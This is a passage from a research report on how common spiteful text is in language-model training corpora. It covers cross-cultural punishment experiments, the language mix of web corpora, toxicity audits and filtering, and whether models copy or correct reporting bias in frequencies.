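The people who write most of a country's text may behave quite differently from its students, so Greek text won't necessarily contain more spite than Australian text even if students in Athens punish generosity more than students in Melbourne do. Herrmann and his co-authors chose undergraduates of similar age and class, which makes the cities easier to compare but the participants less typical of their countries. A corpus contains the work of journalists, advertisers and forum regulars, many of them much older than the students.

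Differences in how much people write can also cancel out a large difference between societies in the share of people who are spiteful. If 10% of people in one country are spiteful and write twice as much as everyone else there, while 30% of people in another are spiteful but write half as much as everyone else there, spiteful people write about 18% of the text in both countries.

| | Spiteful people | Their output compared with others | Their share of all text |
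|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 10% | Twice as much | 18.2% |
| Second country | 30% | Half as much | 17.6% |

The second country has three times as many spiteful people, but they write a slightly smaller share of its text.

Even if text from high-punishment societies were more hostile, the punishers may not have written the hostile text. A correlation between societies need not hold for the people within them. For example, in a country where officials often demand bribes, the angriest posts may come from honest people who are sick of paying. The country would have more antisocial behaviour and more anger in its text, but from different people.

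### A language is not a society

The ranking gives some support to the idea that places with a common language resemble each other. The three English-speaking cities (Nottingham, Melbourne and Boston) had the three lowest rates of antisocial punishment. The German-speaking cities (Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen) ranked between tenth and thirteenth highest, and the two Arabic-speaking cities ranked first and third.

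But people in India also write in English. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* compared participants based in the United States and India in a game where one player could steal from another, who could then pay to punish. The Americans very rarely punished a partner who hadn't stolen, while the Indians did so about ten times as often. The Indian participants punished thieves and innocent partners about equally, unless the theft left them worse off than the thief. Some may have misunderstood the game, which would produce the same pattern. Even so, we can't treat the results from Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham as representative of everyone who writes in English.

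Behaviour can differ within a single city too. Schroeder, Pepper and Nettle (2014), in *Local norms of cheating and the cultural evolution of crime and punishment*, studied two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne, one with little crime and antisocial behaviour and the other with a lot. A web page from either neighbourhood would be recognisable only as British English.

In some languages, much of the online text doesn't describe the speakers' lives. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. In up to 25 of those languages, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. Those documents presumably include the story of Cain killing his brother out of envy, but that story isn't evidence of how people in the region treat each other. The corpus also mislabels some languages. Its Bosnian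 section, for example, is mostly Serbian.

### What people can publish

Societies also differ in what people may safely publish. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary by the economist Herbert Gintis on the 16-city experiment. He noted that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment score highly on civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. According to the article, China is an exception, with little antisocial punishment but low scores.

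If Gintis's pattern holds more widely, the societies with the most antisocial punishment may also be those where people are least free to write about it, which would lower the reporting ratio $R$ there. If the odds of a spiteful act were twice as high in one society as in another, but writers in the first were half as willing to describe such acts in public, the two differences would cancel and spite would take up the same share of text in both. But censors usually care more about criticism of the government than about feuds between neighbours, so the effect on reports of spite could be small.

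$R$ might also fall where spite is common. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that people seldom mention what everyone expects. If neighbours in a village often damage each other's fences, one more broken fence may not be worth a post, while people in a village where such damage is rare may write about a single case for weeks.

### How much weight can one society have?

Even a very spiteful society can't add much spite to a corpus if it supplies little of the text. In HPLT 3.0, English makes up 55% of the tokens. Spanish (658 billion tokens) and French (584 billion) make up roughly 2% each, and the Spanish text is split among some twenty countries. The mix of languages varies widely between corpora. In the same comparison by Oepen and his co-authors, English is 78% of FineWeb (including its multilingual part) but only 35% of HPLT 2.0, the previous version of their corpus.

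A language's share of the text also depends on the unit. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes FineWeb's multilingual part, lists 8% more words of Russian than of Mandarin, but the Russian takes up 2.4 times as much disk space. Russian's lead over Mandarin would therefore look much larger in a chart of disk space than in a chart of word counts.

The city with the most antisocial punishment is in Oman, where the main language is Arabic. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss language model, counts about 58 million Standard Arabic documents in FineWeb2. That is 0.2% of the roughly 29 billion documents in FineWeb's English and multilingual parts combined. Even if Omanis wrote a tenth of the Arabic documents, far more than their share of the Arab population, Oman would supply only 0.02% of the total.

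Web addresses give a rough estimate of larger countries' shares of pages. In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, the most common national ending is Russia's .ru, with 4.6% of pages, followed by Germany's .de with 4.4%. Japan's .jp has 2.5% and Britain's .uk 2.0%. Common Crawl reports that 55% of addresses in a 2025 crawl had generic endings such as .com, which could belong to anyone, and 42% had national endings. If Russians used generic endings as often as everyone else, Russia would supply about 11% of pages. This is almost certainly too high, because American sites mostly use .com.

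Only the United States could have a much larger weight. If Americans wrote half of the English in HPLT 3.0, they would have written about 28% of the corpus. The one-half share is an assumption, because the language of a page doesn't show which country its author is from.

The table shows what these weights imply if 1% of text is spiteful in every society but one, whose text contains either twice or ten times as much spite.

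| Society's share of the corpus | Corpus total if its text has twice as much spite | If its text has ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Oman, generous estimate) | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2% (all French or all Spanish) | 1.02% | 1.18% |
| 11% (Russia, high estimate) | 1.11% | 1.99% |
| 28% (United States, if Americans wrote half the English) | 1.28% | 3.52% |

For most countries, then, cultural differences could barely change the total. But if a model were trained on text in a single language, such as Greek, any peculiarity of Greek writing would affect the whole corpus. Such peculiarities may also affect, to a lesser degree, how a multilingual model replies to someone writing in Greek, because a model learns to predict text in context.

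Developers also filter some languages more strictly than others. Apertus's developers kept only the top 10% or 33% of documents by quality score in 20 languages with plentiful text, including Arabic, Greek and Turkish. In the remaining languages, including Korean, they sampled at random. If low-quality pages contain more insults, this would make the Arabic text look milder than the Korean even if Arabic and Korean speakers were equally spiteful.

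### Counts of toxic text in different languages

A simple test of the argument would be to run a toxicity classifier on web text in many languages and compare the results. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, searching more than 100 million documents for toxic text in 17 languages. Most of the documents came from mC4, a multilingual corpus from Google.

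They found that under 0.01% of samples were toxic in nine languages, including Arabic, Korean, French and Swedish. Rates were higher in the others, which include English, German and Russian. Arabic, the language of two of the three cities with the most antisocial punishment, was among the least toxic.

But these rates mainly reflect a filter, because the builders of mC4 had already removed every page containing a word on a list of "bad words". A list that covers Arabic obscenities well and German ones badly would make German look more toxic, even if the original pages were equally hostile. So little toxic text was left in the nine languages that Jain and his co-authors had to translate about 70,000 toxic passages into them to complete their test set.

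Equal scores in German and Arabic may also not mean the same thing, because Jain and colleagues used Google's Perspective, which scores German and Portuguese with separate models. They cite a 2023 paper by Nogara and colleagues that, according to its title, found that Perspective misreads German as more toxic.

Small differences in a classifier's error rates can create a large gap in measured toxicity between languages. Suppose that 1% of pages are toxic in each of two languages, and the classifier catches 80% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless pages in the first language and 1% in the second, it will flag about 1.0% of all pages in the first and 1.8% in the second. A researcher could easily mistake that gap for a cultural difference.

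Translated passages offer a partial check. Jain and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.73 between the scores of original passages and their translations, so passages that score high in one language tend to score high in another. But the correlation would be the same if every German score were 0.1 higher, so it can't rule out a constant shift between languages.

They also gave models the beginnings of documents and scored how toxic the continuations were. In three groups of multilingual models, toxicity was lowest in Russian and Dutch, while all the models wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech. These results don't match the experiments with students, since the Russian city of Samara ranked fourth for antisocial punishment. They also don't match the corpus counts, because Czech was one of the nine languages with almost no toxic text. Jain and his co-authors suspect that models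 do worse in Hindi because they have seen less Hindi text and had less safety training in it.

None of these experiments or counts measures spite in both behaviour and text, so none directly tests whether more spiteful societies produce more spiteful writing. Such a test would need comparable text from each society, with the author's country known, and readers who could judge motive in each language. It would also need more places than the 16 cities, which have only about ten main languages between them. With ten data points, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

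### Do models play differently in different languages?

Researchers have also had models play economic games with prompts in different languages. If a model learned different norms from text in different languages, it might cooperate more in one than in another.

Text from more spiteful societies sometimes does contain more spite. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models played ten rounds of a common-pool game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% in both languages, but in Vietnamese it often fell faster in the early rounds and ended lower. The paper suggests that the models interpret early selfishness more pessimistically in Vietnamese. However, each average comes from only six to ten games per model, and all three models are now old.

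*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) has much more data. Five models played in pairs for stakes that ranged from a hundredth of the normal payoffs to a thousand times as much, which gave 20,000 individual results. How much the models cooperated, and how much the stakes changed this, varied considerably with the language of the prompt. Within each model, the stakes had about twice as much effect in some languages as in others.

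The researchers nevertheless reject a cultural explanation, because the wording of the prompt also differed between languages. An English prompt might use "partner" for the other player, for example, while a translation uses a word closer to "opponent". That difference could make a model cooperate less even if it had learned nothing about the people who speak that language.

Cooperation is also a poor measure of spite, since a player who keeps their tokens may just be selfish. A more informative test would be to have a model play the 16-city game in Greek and in English, with several wordings in each, and count how often the model pays to punish the most generous player. But even a clear difference could come from weaker post-training in Greek rather than spite in Greek text.

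## What have direct counts of training corpora found?

This report estimates the spite in training text from money games and crime reports partly because most leading developers keep their corpora private. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not mention any filtering of harmful text. Anyone can download and search public corpora such as Dolma and FineWeb, but nobody seems to have counted spite in those also. Researchers have counted hate speech, offensive words, extremism and other harmful text, and found rates ranging from 0.01% of documents to almost 18%.

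### The early audits

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, looked for hate speech in a random 1% of the files from a late-2020 Common Crawl release, which came to 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. The HateSonar classifier flagged 4.0% of pages, the newer DELIMIT classifier flagged 5.2%, and 6.4% contained at least three terms from a list of hateful words and phrases.

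The methods picked out different pages, so they agree less than their similar totals suggest. The word list found racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages DELIMIT picked out were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an English corpus built from the April 2019 web crawl. C4's builders had dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. This filter removed 30 million of the 395 million documents that C4 would otherwise have contained, or 7.6%. Dodge and his co-authors sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

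For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues ran one classifier over ten corpora and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence. The rate was 5.8% for C4, 8.3% for the Pile and 16.5% for OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText, which was built from pages linked on Reddit. They also searched for offensive words, which appeared in only 0.01% of C4's documents, because of its word filter, but in 17% of the documents in peS2o, a collection of academic papers.

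### Newer counts

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to sort three million web pages by intent, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It classed pages that promote something harmful as "toxic" and pages that discuss it neutrally as "topical". Toxic pages made up 4.1% of the Common Crawl sample, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb.

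Most of these pages have little to do with spite, since the totals include pornography, drug sales, extreme dieting and misinformation. Pages that promoted hate or violence made up 0.2% of the Common Crawl sample and 0.3% of the other two.

In the newest audit, *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist and hateful text in Dolma. They drew 200,000 documents at random and had language models compare each one with three definitions of extremism. GPT-4o mini then rechecked the flagged documents. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of those that one model had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. She judged ten to be extremist and six to be hate speech. The others included four news reports and four political texts from outside Europe and America that she could not judge without more context.

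They estimate from this that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or one in 2,000, were extremist or hateful. Dolma has roughly five billion documents excluding code, so the same rate would give about 2.5 million such documents.

One of the three definitions, from the researcher J.M. Berger, is close to the group-specific spite that Macé and his co-authors describe. It covers people who think their own group cannot succeed without hostile action against another. GPT-4o mini confirmed 176 of the documents that one model flagged under this definition. Mattheis read ten and judged six to be extremist or hateful. That again gives about one in 2,000, though ten documents are a very small sample.

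| Audit | Text examined | What counts | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, 5.8 million pages | At least one hateful term | 17.8% |
| | | At least three hateful terms | 6.4% |
| | | Flagged by HateSonar | 4.0% |
| | | Flagged by DELIMIT | 5.2% |
| Dodge and colleagues | C4 before its word filter, 395 million documents | At least one "bad" word | 7.6% |
| Elazar and colleagues | C4, 365 million documents | At least one sentence flagged as toxic | 5.8% |
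| | OpenWebText, 8 million documents | The same | 16.5% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl, 1 million pages | Promotes any of five kinds of harm | 4.1% |
| | | Promotes hate or violence | 0.2% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | Dolma, 200,000 documents | Extremist or hateful, after expert reading | 0.05% |

### Why the rates differ

As on Reddit, the result depends on the cut-off. In Luccioni and Viviano's sample, 17.8% of pages contained at least one hateful term, but only 1.2% contained ten or more.

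If one toxic sentence is enough to flag a document, longer documents are more likely to be flagged. Suppose a classifier has a 0.5% chance of flagging any sentence in either corpus, and sentences average 20 tokens. The median C4 document has 227 tokens, or about 11 sentences, so the classifier would flag 5.4% of documents of that length. The median OpenWebText document has 634 tokens, or about 32 sentences, so it would flag 14.8%. These rates are close to those Elazar and his co-authors found, so OpenWebText may look three times as toxic as C4 mainly because its documents are longer. Its high rate is therefore weak evidence that choosing pages popular on Reddit adds hostility.

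The median paper in peS2o has 4,582 tokens. By the same calculation, 68% of papers that long would be flagged as toxic, but the classifier flagged only 9.6%. Length therefore can't be the only factor, and academic papers must be much milder per sentence than web pages.

Averaging over a document has the opposite effect. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the corpus of that name, says that Meta scored each line of Llama 2's training documents for toxicity and then averaged the scores within each document. If one line in a hundred scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.01, the mean is about 0.02. That document would count as clean, though it would be toxic under the one-sentence rule.

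The biggest gap between estimates comes from what researchers count as harm. Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 4% to 6% of Common Crawl pages, while Mendu and colleagues found that 0.2% promoted hate or violence. They may have used different crawls, but the difference probably has more to do with whether they considered a page's intent, since a history of lynching can contain many hateful words without promoting hate or violence.

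### Why none of these counts spite

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) explains that Perspective, the classifier behind the Reddit figures, was trained on ratings from people who looked for obscenity, insults, threats and negativity about someone's identity. Spiteful text can lack all of these, so Perspective would probably miss the sentence about the man who cut up a finished quilt. It might also give a high score to a victim who is describing someone else's cruelty, such as one who writes, "He called me a worthless cow in front of my children, and I still hear it at night."

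Audits miss some toxic pages and wrongly flag others. When Mendu and his co-authors tested Perspective on pages that experts had labelled, it caught only 51% of the toxic ones, partly because it wasn't built to detect things like drug sales. Most of the false alarms from their own program were pages that merely reported an incident of hate or violence.

A language model that classifies text by intent can detect politely worded malice. One text in Mendu and colleagues' collection advises the reader to send a man a photo of a faked positive pregnancy test, copy in his girlfriend, then sit back and relax. GPT-4o labelled it toxic even though it contains no insults. But GPT-4o also gave that label to a sentence claiming that microwave manufacturers don't want to study how microwaves affect food, so the number of texts labelled toxic can't be used as a count of spiteful ones.

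Even a human reader may need to know why someone published a text. One source of extremist or hateful documents in Nikolaev and Mattheis's sample was an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. The people who wrote the chats may have meant harm, but those who put them online were trying to expose the groups.

### False alarms when spite is rare

Suppose that 0.5% of documents are spiteful. A classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the others by mistake. In 100,000 documents, the result is:

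| | Spiteful | Not spiteful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |

The classifier flags 2.44% of documents, almost five times the true share, and only 18% of the flagged documents are spiteful. Harmless documents are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are spiteful documents.

A standard correction can recover the true share. Let $F$ be the share flagged, $C$ the share of spiteful documents that the classifier catches, $A$ the false-alarm rate and $S$ the true spiteful share. The flagged documents are the spiteful ones caught plus the false alarms:

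$$F = S \times C + (1 - S) \times A$$

Solving for $S$ gives

$$S = \frac{F - A}{C - A} = \frac{0.0244 - 0.02}{0.9 - 0.02} = 0.005$$

This works only if researchers know the error rates accurately. The true false-alarm rate here is 2%, and the table shows what they would conclude if they assumed a different rate.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated spiteful share |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.06% |
| 1.9% | 0.61% |
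| 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 2.1% | 0.39% |
| 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 2.5% | −0.07% |

An error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can double the estimate or make it negative. Researchers would have to check about 75,000 harmless documents to measure a false-alarm rate of 2% to within a tenth of a point. The catch rate matters less, since lowering it from the assumed 90% to 60% would raise the estimate only from 0.50% to 0.76%.

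Researchers also have to measure the error rates on the same kind of text as the corpus. Mendu and his co-authors tested GPT-4o on 491 pages, of which 43 promoted hate or violence. It caught 61% of these, and 73% of its flags for hate or violence were correct. That implies about ten false alarms among the other 448 pages, a rate of 2.2%. But on a million random Common Crawl pages it flagged 0.2% in total, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 0.2%. Most of the test pages were about sensitive subjects, which makes mistakes more likely. Using the 2.2% rate in the formula for Common Crawl would give a negative share of hateful pages.

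Checking a sample of the flagged documents takes less work. Elazar and his co-authors did this for personal data after their program found 505 million apparent phone numbers in a corpus of computer code. Only 9 of the 100 they checked were real, so they cut the count to 45 million. In the example above, reading 1,000 flagged documents would give a range of about 16% to 21% for the proportion that are spiteful. Multiplying that range by the 2.44% flagged and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 0.43% to 0.56% of all documents.

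Estimating the total from the documents a model finds requires its catch rate, the share of relevant documents it detects, which is hard to measure for something rare. Nikolaev and Mattheis had no good way to find the extremist documents their models had missed, so they present their figure of 0.05% as a lower bound. Even if they had read 5,000 rejected documents and found nothing extremist, as many as 0.06% of the rejected documents could still have been extremist, which is more than the 0.05% they found.

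### How filters change the mix

The effect of filtering on a corpus's share of spiteful text depends on $K$, the fraction of spiteful text that the filter keeps divided by the fraction of other text it keeps. Nobody has measured $K$, but the audits give some idea of what each kind of filter removes.

C4's word list removed 7.6% of documents but 21% of tokens. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones 427, presumably because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. The list would remove a novel for one obscene line but keep a short, polite account of ruining a neighbour. Dodge and his co-authors also found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Ill will is unlikely to differ that much between dialects, so the list probably removed ways of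 speaking more than spite.

To compare filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of them on samples from the August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They counted how many sentences mentioning well-known people each one removed:

| Filter | Sentences removed |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.1% |
| Two other toxicity classifiers | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Two word lists | 0.4% to 4.2% |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 11% to 17% |
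| Quality classifier modelled on WebText | 33% to 45% |

The ranges cover Western and post-colonial men and women. Sentences about celebrities and politicians may not be typical of the web, but the differences are large. A filter that removes 0.1% of the text can't do much to reduce spite unless spite is rarer than that. Quality classifiers remove so much text that even a slight bias for or against spiteful text could matter more. A classifier that removed 40% of ordinary text but only 20% of spiteful text would raise the spiteful share from 0.5% to 0.67%.

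Well-written text isn't necessarily kind, so such a preference is quite possible. Longpre and his co-authors found that highly toxic documents had higher text quality than less toxic ones. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile and were also high in quality. Luccioni and Viviano ranked their pages by how closely they resembled high-quality text. HateSonar flagged 3.5% of the best third and 5.1% of the worst third, but DELIMIT flagged slightly more of the best (5.8% against 5.7%). The ranking was much better at separating out pornography.

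In Mendu and colleagues' figures, filters also appear to remove sexual pages more effectively than hateful ones. Pages promoting sexual harm made up 2.2% of Common Crawl but only 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb, while pages promoting hate or violence were no rarer in the filtered datasets. The share of pages discussing hate or violence neutrally rose from 1.2% in Common Crawl to 2.8% in C4 and 3.5% in FineWeb, apparently because quality filters remove shopping pages and keep news. If spite follows the same pattern, filtering may increase the share of text that describes spite even as it removes other unpleasant text. These are separate samples, so they don't show what happened to any particular page.

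Developers can also block whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains. Such lists can miss hostile comments on ordinary sites, which supplied many of the extremist and hateful documents in Dolma. But Nikolaev and Mattheis's sample also included five documents from Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment of individuals. That suggests Dolma contains about 125,000 documents from the forum, although a count of five is consistent with anything from 40,000 to 290,000. Blocking that one domain would remove all of these documents, which are probably closer to enacted spite than most of what the audits counted.

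Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, could raise or lower the share of spite. Elazar and his co-authors found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the LLaMA training data, had duplicates. In another corpus, the most repeated text was a notice about registering to log in, which appeared 1.8 million times. If 400 of 1,000 documents are copies of such a notice and five others are spiteful, keeping one copy of the notice raises the spiteful share from 0.5% to 0.83%. But if four of those five are copies of one viral revenge story, keeping one copy of each text lowers the share from 0.5% to 0.33%.

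Machine-written text may dilute spite further. C4 already contained patents that Google had translated by machine, and developers now also use models to rewrite web pages for training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) counted harmful phrases per million tokens in different parts of a training mix and found significantly fewer after a model had rephrased the text or added context. Fewer harmful phrases don't necessarily mean less cruelty, since a model can rewrite a revenge story in polite language without changing the events.

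Some machine-written text is meant to do harm. Website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI companies' crawlers in a maze of generated pages, though they may only want to protect their sites. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched 443 million FineWeb documents and found one of these pages. One page is negligible, but a toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag it.

### An audit that would count spite

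Researchers could count spite directly in an open corpus. They would divide the corpus into sources such as forums, news, fiction and code, using labels like those in Essential-Web, then pick random tokens from each source and read the passage around each one. Picking tokens rather than documents counts a long novel in proportion to its length without requiring anyone to read it all, though readers may need a summary to judge how the story treats an act.

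They would label each passage for the form the spite takes, the apparent motive and whether the text approves. These are invented examples:

| Passage | Form | Motive | Attitude of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The court heard that she poisoned the dogs because the family seemed happy. The judge called it wicked." | Described | Spite | Condemns |
| "He sacked my brother, so I let his tyres down every Friday for a year. Best year of my life." | Described | Vengefulness | Approves |
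| "I hope whoever stole my bike breaks both wrists." | Wished | Vengefulness | Approves |
| "Your poems are a joke and your friends only clap out of pity." | Enacted | Unclear | Approves |

Advice such as the pregnancy test trick would need its own rule, because it doesn't describe an act, wish for one or attack the reader.

To get a total, the researchers would multiply each source's share of the corpus by the spiteful share of its tokens, then add the results. With invented figures:

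| Source | Share of corpus tokens | Spiteful share of its tokens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Forums | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Fiction | 3% | 2% | 0.06% |
| Papers and code | 12% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.19% |

Forums and fiction make up 8% of this corpus but contain more than half of its spite, so the researchers should read more text from them than a simple random sample would include.

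Spite may still be too rare to find by reading alone. If one passage in 2,000 were spiteful, someone who read 10,000 would expect to find five. A language model could screen the passages first, provided that people also read some of those it rejects. Suppose it passes 1% of them and readers judge 30% of these to be spiteful, which is 0.3% of all passages. If the readers also find five spiteful passages among 5,000 rejected ones, the model has missed spite in about 0.1% of all passages, or about a quarter of the spite. With only five finds, that 0.1% could really be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.23%, and the researchers would have to read many more rejected passages to narrow the range.

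Readers will also disagree about some passages. Mendu and colleagues' two experts, each with over five years' experience, had an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They judged whether a page promoted harm, which is probably easier than deciding whether an author wanted someone to suffer or thought they deserved it. Researchers could report the total both with and without the passages whose motive remains unclear.

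## Do language models copy the frequencies in their text or correct them?

If people write about revenge far more often than they take it, a model trained on their writing might treat revenge as common. But it might also learn that revenge is rare, just as a regular reader of crime novels can know that murder is rare. Most of the evidence concerns everyday events and the colours of objects rather than spite, but it suggests that a model can either copy the frequencies in its training text or correct them, depending on what it is asked to write.

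### Breathing, dying and bananas

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison with three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared each verb's score with how often the action happens in a lifetime, estimated from American statistics. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Raw counts from web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so all three models matched the estimated frequencies less closely than the raw counts did.

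The models' estimates were closer than the text counts to the real frequencies of some common actions, such as blinking and eating. But they were further off for breathing and thinking, and for some rare events, such as dying, they were even higher than the text counts. BERT's top verb for "The person is ___" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi also had the largest GPT-2 continue a sentence about a man turning on a tap. One continuation was "water gushed out of the sink", and in another the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

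*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books. The researchers had people rate how often 521 objects come in each of 11 colours. A colour word preceded only 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, but 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. This fits the hypothesis that people seldom state what everyone expects. The colour associations of the language models they tested were closer to the skewed text than to people's ratings.

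Much larger models did better. For *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested the same objects on models with up to 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The scores for Google's PaLM come from prompts with five worked examples:

| Source | Parameters | Typical colour correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | | 36% |
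| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 36% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 44% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 65% |

For objects with a single typical colour, the largest PaLM scored 81%, compared with 44% for the text counts. Larger versions of PaLM also matched people's ratings more closely and the text counts slightly less, so PaLM can't simply have been memorising pairs of words.

The wording of the question may have helped. Liu and colleagues used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", and point out that models may have learned what people write after "most". People use that phrasing to state general truths, whereas someone who mentions a green banana is probably describing an exception. Without the five worked examples, the largest PaLM scored only 43%. Those examples could cover only a few of the 521 objects, so the model must already have had much of the information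 and needed a cue to use it.

### Unlikely but possible

Spite is unusual but possible, and models seem to judge such events less accurately than impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether five models gave a plausible sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with its nouns swapped.

| Plausible sentence | Swapped version | Models correct | People correct |
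|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | Impossible | 93–98% | 100% |
| The nanny tutored the boy. | Unlikely | 74–84% | 95% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than people.

Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. People hardly ever write about laptops buying teachers, but they write a lot about unusual things that really happen. However, human raters' scores for the two versions of an event also differed only about half as much when one version was unlikely as when one was impossible.

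The probability of a sentence also depends on its wording. When the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, people's ratings barely changed (a correlation of 0.90), but the models' scores changed a lot (the highest correlation was 0.56). A model might give "The milliner poisoned the spaniel" a low probability because "milliner" is a rare word, so we can't treat the probability of a spiteful sentence as the model's estimate of how often people do such things.

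### Will scale solve it?

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, the February 2026 paper on captioned images, argues that more data and larger models won't remove reporting bias. Its main test used 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The versions varied in size, length of training and number of captioned images in the training data (80 million to two billion).

Scaling up did not improve answers to questions about where objects were or whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. It helped very slightly with negation, such as recognising that a car is not red. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered scores on three of the four skills.

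Asking people for the missing information worked better. When captioners followed the instructions from an existing dataset, 2 captions in 100 contained a real negation, compared with 52 in 100 when the instructions asked for negation.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to spite in text-only models. The test measured skills, such as counting, whereas the question about revenge is whether a model gets its frequency right. Captions also give unusually little background information, because the reader can see the picture. A large text corpus contains murder rates, criminology textbooks and people remarking that their town is quiet, as well as news about murders.

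The paper's other results are also more encouraging. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on the positions of objects and 97% on before and after, though only 65% on negation. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so we can't tell whether scale or better data produced the high scores. The paper leaves colours out of its tests because a model can learn what "black" looks like from shoes and apply it to horses. This suggests that reporting bias hurts models most when they can't infer the missing information from elsewhere.

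If so, models should be better at correcting for murder than for petty spite, because governments publish murder rates but nobody publishes rates for small spiteful acts, such as pretending to forget to pass on a phone message.

### Asking for a number

Models often do badly when researchers ask them directly how common something is. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a range of models on statistics about the American population and found their knowledge "quite poor".

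*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked eleven models to estimate figures such as the prevalence of illnesses and the distribution of personality traits, and to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but longer reasoning did not consistently help. The models did well on commonly discussed topics and poorly on specialised health data. The share of people who burn a stranger's money is surely a specialised topic, so we should expect poor estimates of it too.

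Models can also get a population wrong when they write its members one by one. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated responses from four models with an American health survey, and found that the simulated responses did not resemble any real population. If models simulated neighbours in the same way, each might be believable, but far too many or too few might do something spiteful, such as poisoning a tree.

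### Predicting what people do with money

The closest evidence on harmful choices comes from dictator games, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol gave GPT-4 the instructions from real experiments and asked it how 1,000 people would choose.

| | People | GPT-4's prediction |
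|---|---|---|
| Average share given | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

In eight experiments, the first player could also take some of the other player's money. On average, people took money, but GPT-4 predicted that they would give it. In another experiment that described the selfish choice as stealing, GPT-4 predicted that 55% of people would refrain, but only 29% did.

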